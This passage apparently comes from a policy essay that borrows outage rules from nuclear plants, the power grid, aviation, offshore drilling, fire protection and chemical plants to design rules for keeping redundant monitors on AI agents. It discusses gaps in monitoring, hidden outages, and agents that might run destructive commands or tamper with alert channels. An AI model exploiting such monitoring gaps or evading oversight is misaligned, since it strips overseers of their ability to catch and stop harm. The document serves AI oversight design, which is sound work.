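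The difference between 30 days and 6 hours supports a shorter limit for a blocking monitor than for a detection-only monitor. But a drafter shouldn't copy the 30 days, because the accident instruments matter mainly after something else has gone wrong and other alarms have sounded, while reviewing transcripts may be the only way an AI company learns that an agent has misbehaved.

Placing a channel in trip also works for some AI monitors. Suppose three monitors vote on each command, and the system blocks the command when two vote to block it. If one monitor goes down, the company can record a permanent vote to block from it, so that one more from either of the others is enough. The system still stops any command that two of the three would have stopped, but with more false alarms. This doesn't help with A and B, because either can block a command alone, so a permanent vote to block from A would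 stop the agent.

Under the requirements the NRC wrote after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a hydrogen monitor doesn't have to run all the time in normal operation, as long as it is working within 30 minutes of the start of emergency cooling. So a monitor that is off can be acceptable if someone can turn it on before it is needed. That standard is hard to apply to AI agents, because an agent can run a destructive command in less time than a person takes to read an alert.

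The NRC accepted 99% availability instead of the single-failure criterion for one computerised display of the reactor's water level. This allows about 88 hours of outage a year without a second display, but the plant also needed other ways to detect that the core was losing its cooling. An availability figure is easy to audit, but by itself it doesn't prevent all 88 hours from falling when the display is most needed.

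### Two detectors for every area

The nuclear requirement most like "an AI agent must have two monitors" concerns criticality alarms, which warn workers to get out when uranium or plutonium has accidentally started a chain reaction. Under federal rule 10 CFR 70.24 (eCFR, *Criticality accident requirements*), a company that handles more than a set amount, such as 450 grams of plutonium, needs a system that can detect a chain reaction of a specified strength within one minute. The rule also states: "Coverage of all areas shall be provided by two detectors."

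This wording counts detectors by area. A building with ten detectors breaks the rule if one storeroom is within range of only one of them. An AI rule could likewise count monitors separately for each route by which requests reach the model. Such a count would have shown that Anthropic's contractor platforms had no working classifiers.

The federal requirement is stricter than the industry standard, which accepted coverage by one reliable detector, according to NRC's guide to the rule. But the federal rule sets no limit on how long a detector may be out of service and doesn't specify what happens when one is away for calibration. The word "coverage" supports an auditor who refuses to count the missing detector, but the company might then have to stop work in that area for every calibration, unless it had a spare or its licence provided otherwise. A drafter who borrows this rule for AI should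 add a limit on out-of-service time.

Nuclear operators can be excused from the alarm requirement, but on stricter terms than the standing exemptions that AI companies give themselves. Under NRC's *Criticality accident requirements*, a reactor owner can do without the alarms by following other rules. One forbids handling or storing together more fuel assemblies than would stay safely below a chain reaction under the worst feasible conditions. A similar rule, 10 CFR 76.89, lets the operator propose areas to leave unmonitored, but the operator must describe how it will prevent an accident there, and the Commission must approve. An AI company that wanted to leave some traffic unmonitored could likewise have to name the traffic, explain what keeps it safe, and get outside approval.

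### Bypassing a channel and showing that it is off

Engineers have to test a reactor's shutdown sensors while the reactor is running, which often means bypassing one. Two standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) deal with this. The NRC's *Criteria for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* notes that federal regulations incorporate both IEEE 279 and the 1991 edition of its successor, IEEE 603.

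IEEE 279 requires a design in which operators can take one channel out of service for testing or maintenance while the remaining channels still meet the single-failure criterion. A system with four channels can usually do this. A one-out-of-two system, in which either channel can trigger protection alone, can't do this because it has only one channel left during the bypass. The standard allows an exception for these systems if someone shows that they remain reliable enough, for instance because the bypass is very short. IEEE 603 has a similar exception.

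Monitors A and B form a one-out-of-two system. If an AI rule were based on these standards, the company would have to justify the four hours before the upgrade, and needing to install a new version wouldn't be a sufficient reason.

IEEE 279 also requires the control room to show when someone has bypassed a safety channel or deliberately made it inoperable. The NRC issued its guidance on this, Regulatory Guide 1.47, in May 1973, according to the agency's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, and revised it in 2010. Schwencer explained that the display should normally be automatic for any safety system that operators expect to disable more than once a year. It should also cover support systems, so that when someone bypasses the cooling water, the display shows the generator that needs it as unavailable.

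Schwencer insisted on automation because people are bad at keeping status boards up to date. He wrote that staff errors had disabled safety systems at an "excessive rate" over several years. Workers had taken equipment out of service incorrectly, or returned it when it didn't work, even though plants were already required to have a second person verify the status of safety equipment. He accepted that some displays couldn't practically be automated. For those, he suggested that an operator switch the indicator on by hand and that the plant test the equipment before returning it to service.

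He also rejected ordinary status lights as a substitute. A light that shows a pump is running doesn't show whether the safety system is available. Many software dashboards have the same weakness, because they show that a monitor's process is running even though it may be receiving no traffic. For monitor A, a better display would show how many commands the agent issued in the last minute and how many of them A checked.

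### An outage with no limit and an outage nobody noticed

NRC's *Issue 48* describes a gap in the time limits. In July 1980, three months after the letter about operability, NRC staff pointed out that some plants' specifications didn't limit how long the electrical buses that power vital safety instruments, or the equipment that feeds those buses, could be out of service. An operator could therefore leave one of these power sources out of service indefinitely without hiding anything or breaking a rule, and the safety systems that relied on it might no longer survive a single failure.

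Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory evaluated the problem and supported a limit of 72 hours per year. This is about 0.8% of the year, close to the 1% downtime implied by the 99% availability that the NRC accepted for the water-level display. An annual limit also restricts repeated short outages, which a limit on each outage does not. A company that switched monitor A off for eight hours every working day would reach the annual limit in nine working days. The NRC merged the issue into a broader one on electrical power in November 1986, more than six years after the staff raised it.

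At Three Mile Island, the time limits didn't help because nobody knew that the equipment was out. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that normally supplied water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The auxiliary feedwater pumps started automatically, but no water got through because valves in the lines were closed. Workers had probably left them closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had indicator lights for the valves, but a maintenance tag hung over one of the lights, and the operators took about eight minutes to find the closed valves and open them.

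The closed valves contributed far less to the accident than another valve, which stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. But the case shows why the definition of "operable" has to include everything between a safeguard and its effect. An inspector who counted pumps that morning would have found them all in place and able to run. The auxiliary feedwater system still couldn't do its job, and having several pumps didn't help, because the closed valves blocked them all.

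The NRC's guidance on displaying bypasses was nearly six years old by then. A requirement that came out of the accident calls for "automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems", as quoted in the NRC's guidance for reviewing plant designs. The word "operable" matters because a display that reports only deliberate bypasses might not reveal a valve that someone forgot to reopen.

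### Questions an auditor would ask

An auditor who applied the nuclear rule to an AI monitor would need answers to these questions:

- What is the monitor supposed to do, on which traffic, and when did someone last test it on that traffic?
- What does it need in order to work, including data feeds, permissions and people to answer alerts, and was all of that working?
- When did it stop working, and when did someone first find out?
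- Did anyone check that the other monitor was operable before switching this one off, and did it stay operable throughout?
- How long may this outage last, and how many hours has the monitor been out this year?
- Does a display show automatically that the monitor is off, and who sees it?
- What must the company do if time runs out or the other monitor fails, and can the staff on duty do it without asking permission?
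- Who tested the monitor before it counted again?

The company in the four-hour case could answer several of these questions from its outage log. But the log wouldn't show whether B was really checking commands between ten and two, so the auditor would need B's records for those hours.

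## Deciding what a declared outage excuses: the electricity grid rules

An auditor who finds that monitor A isn't operable still has to know whether the company must provide a third monitor until A is back. Electric utilities faced the same question about whether a utility required to have two control centres needs a third while one is closed for repairs.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and they become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards on control centres apply to reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide region; transmission operators, which run the lines in their own area; and balancing authorities, which keep generation matched to demand.

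### Data links in the control room

Control room staff need live data from neighbouring organisations to manage the grid. NERC's standard IRO-002, *Reliability Coordination*, requires each reliability coordinator to have "redundant and diversely routed" equipment for exchanging this data inside its main control centre, so that no single broken switch, router, server, power supply or cable can stop the flow. The standard TOP-001 puts the same duty on transmission operators and balancing authorities.

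NERC's *Data Exchange Infrastructure and Testing Requirements* (2021), a guide to complying with both standards, includes a design that isn't redundant despite having two firewalls, two sets of switches and two servers, because all the data enters through one router. If that router fails, the duplicate equipment receives no data. NERC recommends adding a second router with its own connection to the outside network.

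When one of the two paths is out of service, the operator doesn't have to install a third. In its explanation of the requirement, NERC says that operators need not add components "solely to provide for redundancy" during planned or unplanned outages. NERC reasons that redundancy exists to keep data flowing during outages, maintenance and testing. An operator who runs on one path while repairing the other is using the redundancy as intended.

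This explanation is in the supplementary material at the back of the standard, but the numbered requirements don't mention outages of individual components. An auditor who read only the requirements could reasonably conclude that the operator must have two working paths at all times. Anyone writing a similar rule for AI should put the exception in the rule itself.

Operators must test the redundancy at least once every 90 days. If a test fails, they must begin restoring the redundancy within two hours. NERC's guide suggests taking a router out of service and checking that the data still arrives by the other path, then testing a different component in the next 90 days. A real breakdown also counts as a test if the backup path keeps the data flowing.

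So the standard test is a short planned outage. If the rule required two working paths at all times, an operator with only two would break it by carrying out the mandatory test.

The two-hour limit applies only to starting the repair, and the standard sets no deadline for finishing it. An operator who takes more than eight hours to start gets NERC's worst violation grade, "severe", but no grade depends on how long the repair takes. The main check on a slow repair is the next test. An operator who left one path broken for a year would fail about four tests in a row and have to keep records of them.

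Regular testing also limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. Anthropic's eleven-month gap on its contractor platforms, for example, would have spanned at least three tests at 90-day intervals.

### Backup control centres

Fire or flood could disable a whole control centre, including both data paths, so NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008) requires a backup. A reliability coordinator must have a second control centre, either its own or another organisation's. Transmission operators and balancing authorities can also pay someone else to provide the backup. The main centre and the backup must not depend on each other. Each organisation must plan to have the backup fully running within two hours of losing the main centre, and must test the plan once a year, including running the backup for at least two continuous hours.

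To avoid requiring a third centre, the standard specifies that "a backup facility is not required during" planned outages of either centre lasting two weeks or less, or unplanned outages of either centre of any length. A parallel exception covers organisations that pay for their backup.

NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Initial Ballot* (2010) explains the difference. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, had objected that a planned outage of more than two weeks seemed to require a third facility, while an operator that lost a centre unexpectedly had six months just to submit a plan. The drafters saw no conflict, because an operator chooses when a planned outage starts and roughly how long it lasts, and can organise the work to fit a limit. It has little or no control over an unplanned outage, so any fixed limit could eventually force it to have a third system, which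 the drafters considered unreasonable.

The drafters gave less explanation for setting the limit at two weeks. Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the north-western United States, wanted three or four. The drafters replied that they had put two weeks to the industry several times, that it suited most situations they could think of, and that Bonneville had given no specific reason for more. The limit is a negotiated judgement and is not evidence that two weeks would be right for a software monitor.

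NERC (2010) also published comments on an earlier draft, in which some utilities objected to treating planned and unplanned outages differently. Wisconsin Public Service argued that an outage of a given length affects the grid the same way whether or not it was planned. That is hard to dispute, and the nuclear time limits don't make the distinction either. But the utility wanted to delete the two-week limit, which would have left planned outages as open-ended as unplanned ones. Baltimore Gas and Electric pointed out the same inconsistency, noting that after an unplanned loss an operator had to explain how it would restore the backup but had no deadline for doing so.

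The final standard kept that arrangement. An operator that loses either centre and expects the loss to last more than six months must send a recovery plan to its regional overseer within six months of the loss, but the standard sets no deadline for finishing the recovery. If a fire destroyed the main centre on 1 January, the plan would be due by 1 July, and the operator could lawfully run on the backup alone for as long as rebuilding took.

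The six months run from the date of the loss. A group of grid operators asked for the period to start when the loss is discovered, because an operator might not notice it until the next periodic check, but NERC didn't adopt the change. The nuclear repair period, by contrast, normally starts when a senior operator recognises the problem. Counting from the loss gives grid operators a reason to look for faults, but it can be harsh on an operator that tests on schedule and still finds a fault late.

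The exception doesn't apply to planned outages of more than two weeks. Several utilities complained that the text left out the drafters' account of what should happen in that case, and they proposed letting the operator agree on a plan with its regional overseer. The final standard doesn't include that option, so the operator has to arrange a third facility or keep the work within two weeks.

The wording leaves two more gaps. Read literally, an exemption for an outage "of two weeks or less" doesn't cover even the first day of a planned 20-day outage, while one for "the first two weeks of any planned outage" would. The standard also doesn't cover a 10-day job that goes wrong and takes 20. An operator would surely argue that the extra days were unplanned and therefore had no limit. An AI rule could avoid both problems by setting a single time limit that starts when the monitor stops, whatever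 the reason.

NERC revises its standards often, so anyone who cites them should check the version. The exception for backup centres is in EOP-008-2, which FERC still listed as approved in paperwork for a 2024 case. IRO-002-7 dropped an unrelated requirement about planning data but kept the duties on redundancy and testing. NERC's 2021 guide quotes TOP-001-4, so a drafter who borrows the guide's wording should check it against the current TOP-001.

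### What the exceptions leave in place

Neither exception states that the missing unit counts toward the requirement. EOP-008 provides that "a backup facility is not required" for a certain time, which removes the duty to have a backup but doesn't change which facilities count. If a closed control centre still counted as one of the two, the operator would already meet the requirement and the drafters wouldn't have needed an exception. In responses that NERC published, one commenter on an earlier draft took the two-week clause to mean that the drafters were accepting some risk for a limited time. On that reading, too, the operator lacks a backup but is allowed to operate without one.

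The rest of the standard still treats a centre that is out as missing. The operator's plan must include steps to manage the risk to the grid while either centre is out. For an AI company, this would mean deciding before the upgrade what to do differently between ten and two, such as keeping the agent away from the payment system. The company would be allowed to run without C only if it had such a plan.

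The data-link standard gives more support to counting all installed equipment. A reliability coordinator can use system diagrams and specifications to show that it has redundant equipment. A diagram doesn't show whether a router is switched on, so an auditor who checks only the diagram would count routers that are off. A company could argue by analogy that it "has" two monitors because its system design includes two.

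But the diagram satisfies only one of the requirements. The operator must also test the equipment and, after a failed test, begin to "restore redundant functionality". The word "restore" implies that the standard treats redundancy as lost when a path fails, even though the diagram hasn't changed. NERC has in effect set two requirements, one for redundant design and one for working redundancy, and an operator can meet only the first on paper. An AI rule could do the same, as long as nobody accepted the design document as proof that the monitors were on.

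The exceptions also don't help an operator that loses both units. IRO-002 has a separate requirement that a reliability coordinator monitor its part of the grid, and that requirement has no exception for outages. A coordinator that lacks redundant equipment but can still exchange data commits a "high" violation, while one that can't exchange data at all commits a more serious "severe" violation. Under similar rules, if monitor B crashed at noon while A was off, a company would still have no duty to supply C as a spare, but it would be violating the more basic duty to monitor the agent.

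### Planning for the next failure during an outage

A third NERC standard, TPL-001, gives planners more to do when they know of an outage, whereas under EOP-008 a known outage can suspend a duty. TPL-001 covers transmission planning, in which engineers use computer models to check whether the grid will cope with demand and breakdowns in future years. They must include known outages in the model and then test what happens if another piece of equipment fails. If the grid can't cope, they need a plan to fix it.

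Version 4 of the standard required planners to include only outages of six months or more. In Order 786, FERC (2013) approved that version but told NERC to change it, because FERC was concerned that the six-month threshold could leave planned maintenance on significant equipment out of the studies. NERC's *Project 2015-10 Single Points of Failure TPL-001 Cost Effectiveness* (2018) summarises FERC's finding that shorter outages could still matter in the off-peak seasons, when demand is lower.

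Suppose three power lines feed a city, and each can carry 400 megawatts. Demand peaks at 700 megawatts in summer. If one line fails, the other two can carry 800 megawatts, so the city keeps its power. In spring, demand is only 500 megawatts, and the utility takes one line down for three months of maintenance. If a second line fails during that time, the last one can carry only 400 megawatts, and part of the city loses power.

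Under the six-month threshold, the planner could have omitted the three-month outage. The model would then have included all three lines in spring, with 800 megawatts of capacity after a failure, and the city would have passed easily. Lower demand makes spring look safe, but it is also why the utility does its maintenance then.

NERC removed the six-month threshold in version 5. According to its training material (NERC, 2020), planners now choose which outages to study through their own procedure. They must have a technical rationale for the choice and make it available. NERC chose not to prescribe one procedure for the whole continent. Letting planners choose avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but an auditor now has to judge whether a planner's reasons for leaving out an outage are good enough, which takes more expertise than checking whether the outage lasted six months.

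The new version also expanded planners' duties for equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as a large transformer. If the owner has no adequate strategy for spares, the planner must study how stable the grid would be without that equipment, though the standard doesn't require the owner to buy a spare.

The correction took almost ten years. FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (2020) approved version 5 as an improvement in how planners handle maintenance outages, and the standard took effect in July 2023. By then, FERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2023) called it TPL-001-5.1.

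### Why the grid has two answers

The two answers suit people with different choices. A transmission planner looks years ahead and, in the example, could move the maintenance to a month when demand is below 400 megawatts, arrange for a local power station to run, or recommend another line. A control-centre operator who has just lost the main centre has only the backup and can't get a third centre within hours.

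The standards also protect different things. TPL-001 requires the grid to be able to keep supplying power and lets the planner choose how. A strict version of EOP-008 would mandate one particular remedy, another control centre with its own equipment and trained staff. That is a lot to require for an occasional two-week gap. When FERC approved the first version with the exceptions, its *Approvals of Reliability Standards* (2011) estimated that about 27 organisations still had to arrange a second means of control, let alone a third.

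The consequences of a second failure differ too. If an overloaded grid loses another line, customers may lose power at once, but a grid without a working control centre can often keep running for a while. FERC accepted a gap of up to two hours while the backup takes over, though it warned that the gap could increase the risk to the grid and reserved the right to revisit the limit once drills had produced data. It had reason to worry, because the official report on the August 2003 blackout, which Consolidated Edison quoted in its comments on EOP-008, named operators' poor awareness of the state of the grid as a principal cause.

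The argument against requiring a third unit is weaker for AI monitors. A third monitor needs no building, and its operator may be able to run it only during upgrades. A third unit also need not lead to a fourth and a fifth, because a single spare keeps two running if the company takes down one monitor at a time. Cost could still be a fair objection where each monitor is a large model that reads everything an agent does, but the company should have to show the figures.

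AI companies are also in the planner's position more often than the control-room operator's. A company that upgrades monitor A every month knows a year ahead that A will be off twelve times. It can ask the planner's question before deploying the agent: with A off, what happens if B fails? One good answer is to build the system so that the agent can't run a command until B has approved it. If B crashes, the agent stops. The company would lose some working time, but no command would go through unchecked, and it wouldn't need C to achieve this. (The method doesn't help if B keeps running and wrongly approves something.)

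A drafter can combine both grid answers in one rule. The company would have to show in advance that its system would stay safe if one monitor failed while another was down for maintenance. For a limited time during the maintenance, it wouldn't have to supply a spare.

### Incentives to declare an outage or hide it

If every recorded outage is a violation, an engineer who logs A's upgrade creates evidence against the company. The company could avoid the violation by stopping the agent or supplying C, but two easier options are to postpone the upgrade or to do it without logging it. Both are worse for safety than a recorded four-hour gap, because an old monitor may miss attacks that the new version would catch, and nobody can take precautions during an outage they don't know about.

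Penalising a company for every minute a monitor is off would also give it another reason to test as little as possible. In the 2010 comments, Avista, a utility in the north-western United States, supported the backup standard but worried that the annual test might require shutting down its main control centre completely, which it considered too risky. The drafters replied that simulating the loss of the centre would be enough.

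The opposite danger is that a company declares A out of service in January and still says it is being upgraded in December. Declaring an outage takes almost no effort, and the company saves the cost of running A. Without a time limit, an excused outage can become an indefinite exemption that nobody had to approve.

NERC's rules only partly prevent this. EOP-008 limits each planned outage of a control centre to two weeks, but it doesn't limit the total per year. An operator could repeatedly close its backup for two weeks and reopen it for a day, leaving itself without a backup about 93% of the time. Its other duties, including the plan for managing risk during outages, would make this awkward, but the exception itself doesn't forbid it.

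The distinction between planned and unplanned outages creates another bad incentive, because an operator has two weeks to replace an ageing system on schedule but no fixed limit if it waits for the system to break. Few operators would let a control centre fail on purpose, because an unexpected failure is dangerous and expensive for them too. But letting an old software monitor decay until it stops working may do the company little harm, and outsiders would struggle to prove that anyone had seen the failure coming.

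The drafters' defence of the distinction also applies poorly to AI. A utility that can't control how long a repair takes also can't switch off the grid while it waits. An AI company may not know how long it will take to fix a broken monitor, but it can usually stop the agent, so it still controls how long the agent runs with only one working monitor. An AI rule could reasonably set a time limit for breakdowns as well as upgrades, and require the company to stop or restrict the agent when the time runs out.

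A subtler problem with TPL-001 is that it gives utilities some reason to wait until the study is finished before scheduling maintenance. Planners only have to study outages they know about, and each one they study means more work and possibly an expensive fix. An AI company that had to analyse every planned upgrade might likewise start describing its upgrades as urgent repairs.

One safeguard in IRO-002 depends less on honest labels. Each reliability coordinator must give its system operators, the people running the grid from the control room, the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring equipment. Under a similar rule in the four-hour case, whoever was supervising the agent that morning could have told the engineer to wait until the agent had finished a risky job. The approval would also leave a second record of the outage, made by someone with a reason to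 care whether A came back on time.

It is hard to know how often companies would hide outages under a stricter rule, because hidden outages leave no record. A drafter can still use penalties to discourage hiding them. NERC already treats a repair that starts an hour late as less serious than one that starts a day late. An AI rule could treat an unrecorded outage as more serious than a recorded one that exceeds its time limit, so that an engineer whose upgrade was taking too long would have less reason to delete the log entry.

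## Setting a time limit and a substitute: aircraft, offshore wells, fire systems and process plants

A rule that excuses a declared outage must specify how long the outage may last and what the operator must do in the meantime. Nuclear plants get a repair period for each missing component, and grid operators get two weeks for a planned closure of a control centre. Airlines, offshore operators, building owners and chemical plants also run with safeguards out of service, and their rules specify in more detail what must replace them.

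### Aircraft: a list approved in advance

The basic American rule is 14 CFR 91.213 (eCFR, *Inoperative instruments and equipment*). With some exceptions for small aircraft, an aircraft may not take off with broken equipment unless it has an approved minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of service during a flight and sets conditions for each. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work.

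The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves these lists in two stages, as described in its *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). The manufacturer proposes a master list for the aircraft type, and an FAA board develops it. Each airline then writes its own list from the master and submits it to an FAA inspector. The airline's list may be stricter than the master but not looser. An AI rule could copy this arrangement by having the developer of a coding agent publish a list of the monitors that customers may take offline and the conditions for doing so. Each customer could then make the list stricter but not looser.

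For each item, the list gives the "number installed" and the "number required for dispatch". EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, uses the same two columns. Because both figures are listed, nobody has to argue about whether an aircraft "has" two of something. The lawyer and the auditor in the four-hour case were stuck because their rule had only one number. It could have required the company to install two monitors and stated how many must be working for each kind of task.

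Some equipment can never go on the list, including anything that the aircraft's certification requires and that is "essential for safe operations under all operating conditions". An AI rule would need a similar exclusion, and an obvious candidate is the last working monitor that can block the actions of an agent with access to live systems.

The FAA uses "deferral" to mean permission to delay a repair. For example, its master list lets an Airbus A320 fly at night with one of its two landing lights out, according to doc.surf, a wiki mirror. Suppose one fails on 1 June and the pilot records it in the maintenance log. A technician checks the airline's list, confirms that the aircraft meets the conditions, and attaches a placard marking the light as inoperative. The placard is meant to inform and remind the crew and maintenance staff, according to an FAA definition quoted in ATP's *Mastering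 MELs Webinar Resources and Q&A Response*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inoperable instruments and equipment* also requires airlines to give the crew direct access to the list before every flight.

The deadline depends on the item's repair category. A glossary from Aviatize, an aviation software vendor, gives three consecutive calendar days for category B, ten for category C and 120 for category D, none of them counting the day of discovery. If the airline's list puts landing lights in category C, the ten days run from 2 June to 11 June. After that the aircraft is not airworthy, although the light is no more broken than it was the day before. (The FAA's authorisation can include conditions for an extension.)

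If the other light fails on 5 June, the airline can't wait until the 11th, because the aircraft no longer has the one light it needs at night. It may still be able to fly by day, since the FAA gives landing lights as an example of equipment that an aircraft can do without if it won't operate at night. The restriction to daytime flying substitutes for the light by removing the situation in which the pilot would need one.

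Category A has no standard number of days. The list sets a separate limit for each item, and Bentley (2017) explains that the limit can be measured in flight time or cycles (roughly, individual flights) instead of days. Limits based on use suit AI agents well, because an agent that issues 50 commands in four hours has much less exposure than one that issues 50,000. A drafter could therefore limit an outage to a number of commands as well as a number of hours.

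The FAA warns that the list isn't meant to let aircraft fly with inoperative items indefinitely. For small aircraft that operate without a list, a qualified pilot or mechanic decides whether the broken item is a hazard. The FAA said in a legal interpretation that these aircraft can't fly indefinitely with the item still broken either.

Airlines have used minimum equipment lists since 1953, according to the FAA, so they are a well-tested model. But the lists deal mainly with breakdowns. An airline can install new equipment while the aircraft is on the ground, so it has little need for permission to fly halfway through an upgrade. A company whose agent works in separate jobs could likewise upgrade monitor A between jobs, but an agent that serves customers day and night has no idle period for the upgrade.

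### Offshore wells: stopping work or posting a person

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of an oil or gas well. If pressure starts to force oil or gas up the well, the crew can close the valves around the drill pipe, or cut through the pipe and seal the well. Federal rules require some of a preventer's control equipment to be redundant. A preventer on the seabed needs a redundant system of pods, the underwater units that pass on commands from the rig. Every preventer also needs two full control stations, one on the rig floor and one away from it.

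The eCFR text of 30 CFR 250.738 requires a crew that finds a pod or control station not working properly to suspend operations until it is operable. The rule allows no time for repairs while operations continue, even if the other pod works. This is the plain operable count from the first table, with stopping as the only way to comply. Such a strict rule makes sense because a blowout can kill the crew and cannot be undone.

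A crew that needs to repair the preventer must first put the well in a safe, controlled condition, for example by setting a cement plug. The District Manager, a local official of the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), must approve that condition. Before drilling resumes, an independent third party must document the repairs, and the District Manager must approve again. In February, BSEE (2026) proposed changes to failure reports and record-keeping that would not change the operating requirements.

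The rule also covers equipment that the operator didn't have to install. For example, if an operator adds an extra set of shear rams (the blades that cut the pipe), it must test and maintain them like the required ones. If the extra set fails a test, the operator doesn't have to replace it, but work can't resume until an independent third party confirms that the failure doesn't make the preventer unfit and the District Manager accepts the report.

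A broken spare can also cause harm in software. Suppose a company adds a third monitor, C, and its software runs a command when two of the three approve. If C crashes and the software counts its missing response as approval, the agent is less safe than it was with two monitors. An auditor should therefore ask about C even if the rule never required a third monitor.

The objection is that this discourages spares, because a driller who never bought the extra rams can't be stopped by their failure. The rule softens this a little by letting an operator label certain rams as having no current use and skip their tests until it wants to use them. Another offshore rule is more lenient about failed spares. Some subsea pumps need two working pressure sensors on each side. If the operator installs more, the eCFR text of 30 CFR 250.875 lets the pump keep running as long as two on each side still work.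 A working C would likewise let the company keep operating in the four-hour case.

Once a well is producing, the platform relies on many smaller safety devices, such as sensors that shut off the flow when the pressure is too high or too low. eCFR's *General platform operations* (30 CFR 250.869) allows operators to bypass these devices only for startup, maintenance or testing, and limits them to the minimum number of devices. The operator must flag each bypassed device with a visual indicator and have someone monitor the function it normally performs.

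The person monitoring must be able to act on what they see. On a platform with a computerised safety system, the control station must display the relevant conditions, show which devices are in bypass, control the whole safety system, and let that person override the bypass and start a shut-in (closing off the flow from the wells). The rules are stricter for emergency shutdown, fire detection and gas detection. The operator generally can't bypass these systems for startup without BSEE's approval, and if it bypasses parts of the emergency shutdown system for maintenance, it must provide equivalent protection.

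This section of the rules sets no limit in hours on a bypass. The closest it comes is in the rule on low-pressure sensors, which have to be bypassed while a pump starts because the pressure is low until the pump has run for a while. If the bypass may last longer than 45 seconds, someone has to keep watch.

In practice, operators have stretched the permission. BSEE (2025) inspected five production platforms, each run by a different company, and found that staff weren't properly recording bypasses even where company policy required it. One operator allowed bypasses of up to 12 hours after only a conversation between the control room operator and the installation manager. Several companies' procedures didn't define "maintenance" well, and those companies took it to include repair and troubleshooting.

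Operators also tended to choose the broadest bypass available. A single pressure sensor can guard against both high and low pressure, and only the low-pressure function interferes with startup, but the popular "maintenance bypass" turned off both. Some platforms had a selector that bypassed whole groups of devices at once, and little except the operator's competence limited how many were bypassed.

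The worst case closely resembles Anthropic's gap on its contractor platforms. A project team had changed the control software to bypass groups of devices during construction, while the offshore platform was shut down. Nobody reversed the changes, so the platform went back into production with its entire safety system bypassed. The people running it didn't know, so they had no reason to post a watcher. BSEE now recommends that companies document such software changes and confirm that they have been reversed before a project ends. It also recommends that bypass logs record the device, the reason for the bypass, and the dates and times it began and ended.

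### Fire protection: a limit before the substitute begins

NFPA 25, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association, covers the upkeep of sprinklers and other water-based fire systems. It calls an outage an impairment, and separates planned impairments, such as a shutdown to replace a valve, from emergency ones, such as an outage caused by a burst pipe.

The building's owner appoints an impairment coordinator, who must authorise every planned impairment. Before authorising one, the coordinator works out how much of the system will be off and for how long, inspects the affected areas for added risks, and notifies the fire department, the insurer and the supervisors of those areas, among others. Workers must have their tools and materials on site before they shut the water off, which is a simple way to shorten the outage. The coordinator also has tags hung on the control valve and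 at the connection where firefighters attach their hoses.

An emergency impairment leaves no time for this preparation, so the owner first acts to limit injury and damage, and then the coordinator goes through the same steps. The standard therefore waives advance notice but still requires the precautions. The grid rules use the distinction between planned and unplanned losses less well, because they set no time limit on an unplanned loss.

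If the system is out for more than 10 hours in a 24-hour period, the coordinator must arrange one of four measures:

- evacuating the affected part of the building
- posting an approved fire watch, meaning trained people who patrol the area and can call the fire department
- setting up a temporary water supply
- running an approved programme to remove sources of ignition and limit what could burn

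Because NFPA 25 counts the total hours of outage in a 24-hour period, an owner can't avoid the limit by splitting a 12-hour job into two 6-hour outages on the same day. But the owner can still shut the sprinklers off for nine hours every day, and the eight-hour AI rule has the same gap. NFPA 25 also sets no final deadline for the repair. A building can rely on a fire watch for weeks, although the cost of round-the-clock patrols gives the owner a good reason to hurry.

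The association's Life Safety Code, NFPA 101, allows a required fire alarm system to be out of service for only 4 hours in a 24-hour period before the owner must evacuate the building or post a fire watch. The alarm has the shorter limit even though it doesn't put out fires, presumably because people can't escape a fire they don't know about. The nuclear limits gave detection-only equipment the longer time, so a drafter can't assume that a detection-only monitor is always less urgent to restore.

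### Process plants: a limit for each bypass

Chemical plants and refineries use automatic safety systems that shut a process down when, for example, a tank gets too hot. Under IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these systems, a plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. These measures temporarily replace the bypassed device. For example, an operator who can close a valve by hand might watch a separate temperature gauge, or the plant might run at a lower temperature. The standard doesn't set a universal limit on how many hours a bypass may last.

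The plant has to write down these measures and their limits in advance, so that operators know what to do before and during the bypass, how long it may last, and what to check before removing it. Every bypass requires authorisation and a log entry. If the plant can't operate safely with its compensating measures, it must bring the process to a safe state, usually by shutting it down.

When a plant relies on a person responding to an alarm because part of the safety system has failed, the standard treats the alarm as part of the safety system, so it can't be only a message on the ordinary control screen, which might fail too. An AI company that substitutes a reviewer for monitor A should apply the same principle. If the agent can edit the messaging service that carries the alerts, the reviewer may never see an important one.

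This approach has the advantage of fitting each limit to its hazard. But the company that wants the bypass also does the analysis, so the quality of the analysis depends heavily on the company and on whoever checks its work. Chemical engineers have decades of failure data to draw on, while an AI company analysing its first outage would have to guess at most of the numbers. That is a reason to start with a fixed limit and allow longer ones only when the company has evidence to support them.

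### The four regimes compared

The offshore rules take two rows in this table because they treat blowout preventers and platform devices so differently.

| Regime | Who may authorise | Maximum duration | Substitute | Record | What ends operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The airline, under a list the FAA approved | Often 3, 10 or 120 days | Restrictions in the list, such as flying only by day | Log entry and placard | A missed deadline, or too few items working |
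| Offshore: blowout preventer | Nobody, if a required pod or control station fails | None | None | Report to BSEE | The failure itself |
| Offshore: platform devices | The operator, or BSEE for emergency systems at startup | No fixed limit | A person who watches and can shut the wells in | Flag and visual indicator | An abnormal condition that leads the watcher to shut in |
| Fire systems | The impairment coordinator | No final limit, but a substitute after 10 hours in 24 | Fire watch, evacuation, temporary water or fewer fire hazards | Tags and notices to the fire department and others | A decision to evacuate |
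| Process plants | Whoever the plant's procedure names | Set by the plant for each bypass | Measures that a hazard analysis found adequate | Bypass log | Failure to keep the process safe |

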